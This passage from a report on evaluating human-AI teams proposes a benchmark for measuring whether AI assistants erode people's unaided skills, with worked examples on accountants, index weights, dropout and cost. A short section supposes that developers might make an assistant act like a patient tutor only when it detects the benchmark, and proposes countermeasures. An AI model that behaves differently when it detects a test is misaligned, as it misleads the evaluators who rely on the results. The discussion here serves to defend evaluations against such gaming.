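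The control group is harder to define than in a drug trial. A programmer "without AI" may still have an editor that completes lines of code, and participants with internet access can easily open a chatbot. Paskov and colleagues report several remedies, including restricting laptops and letting participants admit to cheating after the study without losing their pay. Participants also know whether they have AI, so their expectations may affect how hard they try.

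The model can change during a study. One interviewee's team noticed that a model had started refusing more requests after an update, and they could no longer get the earlier version. If the update reaches everyone at the same point, the comparison with the control group still holds, but the result describes a changing product rather than a single model. Developers could solve this by keeping a fixed version available until the study ends. Researchers can also use a model they can download and store.

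Even a well-run uplift study is hard to repeat because it needs new participants, who may be better at using AI than those in the last study. An ordinary benchmark takes only an afternoon to run on a new model. Kulveit and colleagues reply that experiments on people have always had to deal with human variation, and that larger samples or testing the same person under several conditions can reduce its effect. Researchers could also retest the old model alongside the new one to see how much of any improvement comes from the model and how much from users' practice.

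*Cyborg evals* proposes a version of this for programming, where it has become hard to find professionals who work without AI. Researchers would compare people using the current model with people using the next one. They could also compare each model alone with a person using it, to see whether the person's contribution is shrinking. *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* describes experiments that randomly assigned professionals to models trained with different amounts of compute. The trend they estimate across many models may stay useful after the models themselves are out of date. But without a group that has no AI, neither design would show whether people had become worse at working alone.

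The cost depends mostly on who takes part. Suppose teams using two models get 75% and 70% of their tasks right. Detecting that difference takes about 1,250 answers per model, by the formula used for the colonoscopy procedures. At ChatBench's rates of pay and nine answers per person, paying participants would cost roughly $1,600 in total. If each answer took an hour of programming at the $150 that METR first paid its developers, the total would be $375,000. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that laboratories share tasks and software, and point to the market for recruiting patients to clinical trials as an example to follow.

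### Simulated users

Having a language model play the person is much cheaper. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) does this to test how AI systems might affect people. Claude Sonnet 5 receives a character, a scenario and a hidden goal, then talks to the AI under test for up to six turns. The simulator and its instructions stay the same for every AI, so the test is easy to repeat.

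Chang and colleagues used GPT-4o to simulate users and compared the simulator with real people. The simulator received a question, wrote the first message a user might send, and after each reply either wrote another message or chose an answer. They then trained the simulator on real conversations covering 60% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The table shows how closely each method's accuracy on individual questions correlated with the accuracy of real people using the two chatbots.

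| | People using GPT-4o | People using Llama |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, answering in its own words | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user without training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The untrained simulator predicted people's results less well than testing the AI alone. It made too few human mistakes and greatly overestimated how well people would do. Training helped, though for Llama the improvement over testing the AI alone was small. The experiment tested the trained simulator on new questions but not on new chatbots, so it doesn't show whether the simulator could rank a model that no person had yet used, which a benchmark would need it to do.

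Other comparisons have also found simulated users to be more competent and patient than real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and rarely vague or frustrated, so the AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulators also gave more favourable feedback. In the Oxford study, simulated patients did better than real participants, and their results correlated only weakly with the real participants' results.

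More realistic simulators may fix part of this. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes work by Naous and colleagues, who trained models on what real users had written instead of asking an assistant to act like a user. AI assistants did substantially worse with these simulators, showing weaknesses that had not appeared with the more cooperative ones. For now, simulators seem most useful for finding faults in a study or product before people try it. Kulveit and colleagues would use them in much this way and keep real participants for the final test.

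### What these tests measure about unaided competence

None of the completed benchmarks tests whether using the AI changed what people can do without it. In ChatBench, half of the participants tried each of the nine questions alone before asking the chatbot about it, so most of these unaided answers came after some use of AI. But Chang and colleagues used the answers to measure how much the chatbot helped on the same question, and no group kept working without it for comparison. CentaurEval mixes assisted and unaided tasks in a balanced order so that any effect of one on the next cancels out. The RealHumanEval and Oxford studies compare separate groups, but neither they nor the safety tasks collected by Shi and colleagues include a later test. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that others study deskilling. Simulated users can't be used to measure it, because a language model playing a programmer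 doesn't lose skills through lack of practice.

Kulveit and colleagues come closest with a proposed pilot in which programmers would fix real faults in open-source software alone, with an AI working beside them, or with an AI working separately. A fourth condition would test the AI alone. Before and after the session, the programmers would also solve a different set of problems without AI. Comparing how much each AI group's scores changed with how much the scores of programmers who worked alone changed would measure how the session with AI affected their skills. Like most withdrawal tests so far, the pilot would mainly detect differences in what people learned that day.

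## Designing a benchmark that scores preserved skill as well as performance

The programming pilot that Kulveit and colleagues proposed lasts a single session, which is too short for an established skill to fade. A longer benchmark could combine methods that researchers have so far mostly used separately. Its designers would:

1. choose a skill and decide why people should keep it
2. choose test items on which neither people nor the AI are near perfect
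3. test everyone without AI
4. randomly assign people to practise with an AI assistant or without AI for several weeks
5. score the AI alone and the team
6. test everyone without AI again, immediately and after a delay.

This is a design assembled from the literature. Nobody has yet run all six steps as a benchmark.

### Choosing a skill worth keeping

Many skills don't need preserving. Autor (2024) lists farriery, typesetting, fur-trapping and spell-checking among kinds of expertise that once paid well and are now antiquated or automated. People also rely on each other's skills. Bownds (2025), in *The Age of De-Skilling*, quotes an essay by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who repeats the classic example that no single person knows how to make a pencil, because it takes foresters, miners, chemists and others. If an AI is always at hand, relying on it may be no worse than relying on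 other people, and a test without AI would measure unaided work that people never have to do.

One reply is that somebody has to supervise the AI. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) reports that AI now generates about three-quarters of Google's new code, which then goes to engineers for approval. But checking work isn't the same as doing it. Rousse and Scapini (2026) describe a new kind of expert who judges work that they may not be able to do themselves. They also warn that AI seems to be eroding the entry-level jobs where people have traditionally learned this judgement. The main point in dispute is probably whether people can learn it in some other way. A benchmark could help settle this by testing how well the same people do the work and how well they judge it.

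AI outages are another reason to preserve human skill. Singh and colleagues mathematically model a firm whose AI outperforms its workers but sometimes fails. They distinguish the AI's capability (how good its output is when it functions) from its reliability (how often it functions). Greater reliability reduces the need for human skill as a fallback, but greater capability doesn't, because even a more capable AI can't do the work during an outage.

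This argument is weak for a reliable AI unless its failures do serious harm. If the AI fails 1% of the time, ten extra points of unaided skill add only 0.1 points to average performance. If mistakes during a failure do 50 times as much harm as ordinary ones, the same ten points are worth about five points of everyday performance. Losing an AI doesn't always cause much trouble either. *Beyond Code* (2025) cites a study of Italy's ChatGPT ban that found no significant overall change in programmers' output, although they had had little time to lose any skill.

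People may also need a skill to learn something else. *Brainrot* (2026) gives the calculator as an example of a tool that does little or no harm to adults' abilities, but these adults already know arithmetic. A child who has never learned it may struggle with algebra. Petit Fours' *On deskilling, policy work, and good parties* (2025) quotes Appiah, who has a broader worry. He says judgement, imagination and empathy "aren't backups; they're daily practices". People need these abilities even if the AI is always available.

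The objection therefore applies to some skills but not others. The designers should state why people need the chosen skill, because the reason determines the test. If people have to supervise the AI, the test should contain AI-written work with planted errors. If they have to take over during outages, it should have them do the whole task without the AI. If they need the skill for later learning, it should include a new topic that builds on that skill.

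Heydari suggests that a skill is more worth preserving when it is hard to relearn, hard to replace, or especially useful when the AI fails. Designers can measure how hard a skill is to relearn by having people practise without AI and recording how long they take to return to their old level.

To find candidate skills, designers could ask people who have recently had to manage without AI. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study, asked office workers each day whether there were any tasks they couldn't complete without a language model. Such answers show where people depend on AI, but not whether the dependence matters.

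Employers and workers may also disagree about which skills to keep. Singh and colleagues point out that part of the benefit of a skill goes to the worker or to their next employer. In their model, firms invest less in skills when workers can change jobs, unless workers care strongly about what a job will teach them. If only employers design a benchmark, it might therefore leave out skills that matter to the workers taking part.

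### Choosing the items

Comparing the person, the AI and the team requires that both partners have room to improve. Shi and colleagues tested 100 to 200 questions from each candidate dataset. They kept a dataset only if the screening AI got fewer than 70% of the questions right and at least 90% of the answer key was correct. Newer models will exceed any such limit on AI accuracy, so designers should keep harder items in reserve.

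Keeping only items that the AI gets wrong, as CentaurEval nearly did, is a poor way to measure how often people add something in ordinary work. A sample of real tasks, minus those that almost everyone gets right, would be fairer.

The AI's score on the unaided test items doesn't matter because people take those tests without it, but people's own scores must have room to rise or fall. If people score 95 at the start, the test can't show much learning, and if they score 5, it can't show much loss. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for this kind of experiment, advises researchers to check for both problems in a pilot study.

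Everyone takes at least three unaided tests, so the designers need several sets of problems that are similar in difficulty. They should randomise the order in which each person gets the sets. Otherwise, a hard final set would look like a loss of skill. Each set should include some kinds of problem that people haven't practised.

An average score can hide which questions people get right. Heydari describes two hypothetical learning histories that both leave people with 68% unaided accuracy, but with different cases correct. People who correctly answer the cases the AI gets wrong are more useful partners for it. Benchmark designers should therefore publish results for each item as well as averages.

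### Running the trial

Everyone takes the first unaided test before the researchers assign them to groups. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends also recording people's experience with AI, then randomising within sets of similar people.

The benchmark needs a group without AI as well as the first test, because people also learn from ordinary practice. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study using logic puzzles, people who never asked for AI help improved substantially between the first test and the last. On the last test, which nobody could use AI for, they solved 3.86 items a minute, compared with 3.42 for people who had asked for help. Participants chose whether to ask, so the AI may not have caused this difference.

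The AI and no-AI groups should have the same instructions, materials and screen layout, and differ only in access to the AI. Researchers also have to choose whether to give both groups equal time or equal numbers of tasks. Equal time suits a workplace where staff who finish early get more work, while equal numbers of tasks suit homework, which students can stop once they finish.

After the practice period, the AI answers the items alone, and the people who have been using it answer them with its help, within fixed limits on time and computing. The same people also take an unaided test that week. Half should take it before the AI-assisted one and half afterwards, so that tiredness or practice doesn't affect only one of the two scores.

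Records of how people used the AI can't replace the unaided test. As *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out, people can use the same tool in different ways while learning, so practice records may not show how much skill they have built. Supervisors should watch the test, and researchers should pay for correct answers so that people have a reason to try. Researchers should also count skipped questions separately from wrong answers. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, people who had mainly asked the AI for answers skipped more questions afterwards than they had in their initial test.

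The delay before the last test has no standard length. A month would be long enough for tiredness and the disruption of losing the AI to wear off. The researchers also have to decide whether people keep using the assistant during the delay, since the test measures whether a loss lasts if everyone stops, and the effect of longer use if they carry on as before. Heydari adds that a test without AI is itself practice, so frequent testing could preserve the skill it is meant to measure. The researchers can check this by giving a random part of each group only the first and last tests.

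### An example with two assistants

Suppose trainee accountants learn to find mistakes in tax returns. For eight weeks, one group works without AI, another uses assistant A, and a third uses assistant B. All scores are out of 100.

| | No AI | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided score at the start | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| AI alone | – | 82 | 78 |
| Team | – | 84 | 80 |
| Unaided score after eight weeks | 66 | 58 | 67 |
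| Complementarity | – | +2 | +2 |
| Preserved competence | – | −8 | +1 |

An ordinary benchmark would rank A first, by 82 to 78. Complementarity can't separate the two, because each team scores 2 points more than its AI alone. The difference appears only in the last row:

preserved competence = unaided score after using AI − unaided score of the no-AI group

For A this is 58 − 66 = −8, and for B it is 67 − 66 = +1.

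A before-and-after comparison would show A's users losing only 2 points, from 60 to 58. But without AI they would probably have reached 66, so the comparison misses three-quarters of the harm. It also overstates the benefit of B, because 6 of the 7 points its users gained would probably have come from eight weeks of ordinary practice.

The delayed test could show that most of the loss was temporary. If A's users scored 63 a month after giving up the assistant and the no-AI group still scored 66, preserved competence would be −3, and a firm might need only a short refresher course. If A's users still scored 58, the firm would have a bigger training problem.

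These results don't settle which assistant the firm should buy. A's team does 4 points better in daily work, and the firm may not need accountants who can find the mistakes themselves. But if it chose A, it would at least know it was giving up some of that skill.

### When a falling baseline looks like progress

The gain from an assistant can appear to grow because its users' unaided ability is shrinking. Users of assistant A score 84 with it and now score 58 alone, so it seems to add 26 points. Users of assistant B score 80 with it and now score 67 alone, so it seems to add only 13. Compared with the group that had no AI, which scores 66, the gain is 18 points for A and 14 for B. The other eight of A's 26 points come from its users now scoring lower alone than that group.

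The same thing can happen over time. For any comparison between a team and a baseline,

change in the gain = change in the team's score − change in the baseline

In Heydari's example from the first section, the team's score falls from 90 to 85 and the unaided person's from 80 to 70, so the gain grows from 10 points to 15. A company that published only this gain could report a 50% improvement in a year when both the team and the person got worse.

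Complementarity stays at 10 in that example, so it doesn't reveal the problem either. The remedy is to publish the scores themselves and compare the team with people who kept working without AI. Suppose those people improve from 80 to 83 over the same period. The team's gain over them falls from 10 points to 2, which shows that the arrangement has become less useful.

### One index or several scores

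Buyers and journalists like a single ranking. The simplest index is a weighted average of the team's score and preserved competence. If q is the weight on preserved competence, then:

index for A = 84(1 − q) − 8q

index for B = 80(1 − q) + q

A and B score equally when the weight q is 4/13, or about 31%. A ranks higher below that weight and B above it. The ranking therefore depends on the choice of q, which the measurements don't determine.

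In this case, if all mistakes did equal harm, the weight could be read as the share q of working time that people had to spend without AI, because average performance would then rank the assistants in the same order as the index. Outages alone would therefore favour B only if they took up more than 31% of working time. If mistakes during outages did ten times as much harm as other mistakes, the figure would fall to about 4%.

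An index can also change how AI companies spend their money. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, model a benchmark designer who chooses the weights and a company that then decides what to improve. Companies put effort into whatever raises the published score, so a plain average directs them towards items that are cheap to improve, even if other items matter more to society. For a single item, the best weight in the model is:

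weight = w × x ÷ (x + r × s)

Here w is the item's value to society, x is how easily effort improves it, s is how much chance affects the score, and r is how strongly the company dislikes risk. Suppose society values a point of team performance and a point of preserved competence equally (w = 1 for both), and r = 1. Team performance is easy to improve and measure (x = 4, s = 1), while preserved competence is hard to improve and its score is noisy (x = 1, s = 4). If work on one doesn't affect the other, the best weights are 0.8 for team performance and 0.2 for preserved competence.

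Preserved competence gets a quarter of the weight that performance gets, even though society values the two equally. The weights in this model are incentives and don't show how much each outcome matters. If testing more people reduced s from 4 to 1, the best weight on preserved competence would rise from 0.2 to 0.5.

The model also depends on someone deciding what society values. To audit existing language-model tests, Haupt and colleagues used a survey of what 1,500 workers wanted AI to do. By this standard, none of the mathematics tests was among the best. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that the standard leaves out consumers, students and safety, among other things.

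Separate scores suit a new benchmark better than a single index, because a hospital, a school and a tax office can each apply their own priorities. But a company can then advertise whichever score looks best. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends naming one main outcome before the study, or a combination of outcomes with justified weights. For this benchmark, the obvious main outcome is preserved competence on the delayed test, with the team's score always printed beside it. If the designers also publish an index, they should state the weight at which the ranking changes.

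### Assistants that withhold help

A developer could raise its preserved-competence score by making the assistant less helpful. Suppose assistant C can solve 82% of the items but answers every request with "What do you think?" Its users practise much as they would without AI. They score 66 alone, so preserved competence is 0, 8 points better than A's. But they score only 67 with C, so complementarity is 67 − 82 = −15, because they can't get C's answers.

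A benchmark should report preserved skill alongside the human-AI team's score and the time people took. An assistant should be called "educational" only if it leaves people better at the task than the no-AI group.

Few assistants have passed this test. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) concludes that earlier assistants that ask guiding questions or limit their answers had prevented losses of skill but not produced gains over working without AI. The trial of Gemini's guided-learning feature in Sierra Leone is an exception.

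Developers could also make an assistant behave like a patient tutor only when it detects the benchmark. To make this harder, researchers should use ordinary customer accounts with the default settings, and let people turn off any teaching mode as they could at home. They should also keep the test items secret so a developer can't train the assistant to coach people on them.

### Dropout and secret AI use

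People may refuse to spend eight weeks without AI. In METR's second trial, one developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Randomising people instead of tasks would give developers less reason to hold tasks back, but METR expects more of them would then refuse to take part.

Dropout biases the comparison most when different kinds of people leave each group. Suppose a fifth of the no-AI group quits, and these people would have averaged 50 on the final test. The rest average 70, so the full group would have averaged 66. The researchers can measure only the 70, so B's preserved competence appears to be −3 instead of +1.

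Paying people separately for the final test, including those who stopped practising weeks earlier, would recover some of the missing scores. Researchers can also promise the no-AI group free access to the assistant afterwards. They should publish how many people left each group and those people's starting scores. If many more people leave one group than another, researchers should look for the reason, since it may be a sign of harm.

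Secret AI use in the no-AI group makes an assistant look less harmful. If a quarter of that group used A, and it affected them as it did the people assigned to it, the group would average 0.75 × 66 + 0.25 × 58 = 64. A's preserved competence would then appear to be −6 instead of −8.

Removing the people who cheated could introduce a new bias, because they may differ from the rest. Keeping everyone in their assigned group is safer for the main result. The researchers can then divide the −6 by 0.75, the difference between the groups in the share of people using A, which gives −8 again. This correction works only if the researchers know how many people cheated and the AI affected those people in the same way as the rest.

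Paskov and colleagues suggest restricted laptops and an amnesty for people who admit to cheating. They also suggest keeping the groups apart, for instance by scheduling them at different times, so that they don't share the AI's answers. Fan considers software that claims to detect AI-written text too unreliable and unfair to build a measurement on.

### Cost and how often to repeat the test

The number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose unaided scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and the designers want an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. Using the formula from the colonoscopy section, adapted for average scores:

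people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 15² ÷ 5² ≈ 141

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends requiring a p-value below 0.005, instead of 0.05, for new claims. This changes the critical value from 1.96 to 2.81 and raises the number to about 240.

Adjusting for people's scores on the first test can reduce the number of participants needed. If first and last scores have a correlation of 0.7, the adjustment removes about half of the variation in last scores (0.7² = 0.49), and about 122 people per group are enough. Three groups then need 366 people, or about 460 if a fifth drop out. Each person would spend 20 hours on the study, with two hours of practice a week for eight weeks and four hours of tests. Paying them $50 an hour, METR's lower rate, would cost about $460,000.

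Few existing studies are this large. The 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed in their interviews had a median of 110 participants. Even with 122 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 2.7 points on either side of each result. A's −8 would clearly be a loss, but B's +1 could be anything from −1.7 to +3.7. The researchers could conclude that B probably did little harm, but not that it taught people anything.

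*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues against this approach. After a trial of the protocol on volunteers, it concluded that studies of this kind should describe how AI changes what people do, and that seeking statistical power made no sense. In the trial, for example, the AI confused volunteers by inventing details about the laboratory equipment. Such observations are a good reason to run a small pilot and to keep recordings of how people use each assistant. But they can't show whether an 8-point difference between groups is due to chance, so a benchmark that compares assistants still needs statistical power.

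Companies could cut the cost by introducing the assistant in stages. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that companies often can't give a new tool to everyone at once anyway. They would have to choose at random which offices got the assistant first, and give everyone the unaided tests.

With eight weeks of practice and a month's delay, the results take at least three months, and a newer assistant may be out by then. But the three kinds of score don't all need updating as often. Testing the AI alone is easy enough to repeat for every release. The team test takes a few hours of people's time and could follow each major release. The full trial might run once a year, or sooner if the assistant takes over a part of the task that people used to do themselves.

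Each repeat of the benchmark needs a new no-AI group, because people's training and familiarity with AI change. It should also include one assistant from the previous round, if the developer still offers that version.

### What to report

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a standard form for stating a result. For assistant A, the result would read roughly, "Among trainee accountants checking tax returns, eight weeks with assistant A lowered unaided scores by 8 points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 10.7) compared with eight weeks without AI." Nobody has yet checked whether studies that follow the guidelines turn out better, but a claim that doesn't fit this form probably leaves out something a reader needs.

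A full report on the benchmark would include:

- the skill, the reason for preserving it, and who took part, including their experience of the work and of AI
- how the researchers chose the items, and how people and the AI scored on them in the pilot
- the assistant's exact version, settings and tools, and who paid for the study
- what the no-AI group used instead, and whether the groups had equal time or equal numbers of tasks
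- the scores of the human alone, the AI alone and the team, with the time and computing each used
- every group's unaided scores at the start, immediately after the practice period and after the delay
- preserved competence at both later tests, with confidence intervals
- separate results for skipped questions, new kinds of problem and planted errors
- how many people left each group, and their starting scores
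- how many people in the no-AI group used AI, and how the researchers found out
- the main outcome and any index weights, with proof that the researchers fixed them before the trial
- the results with and without any people the researchers excluded
- the date of the test, and what change in the assistant would require a new one.
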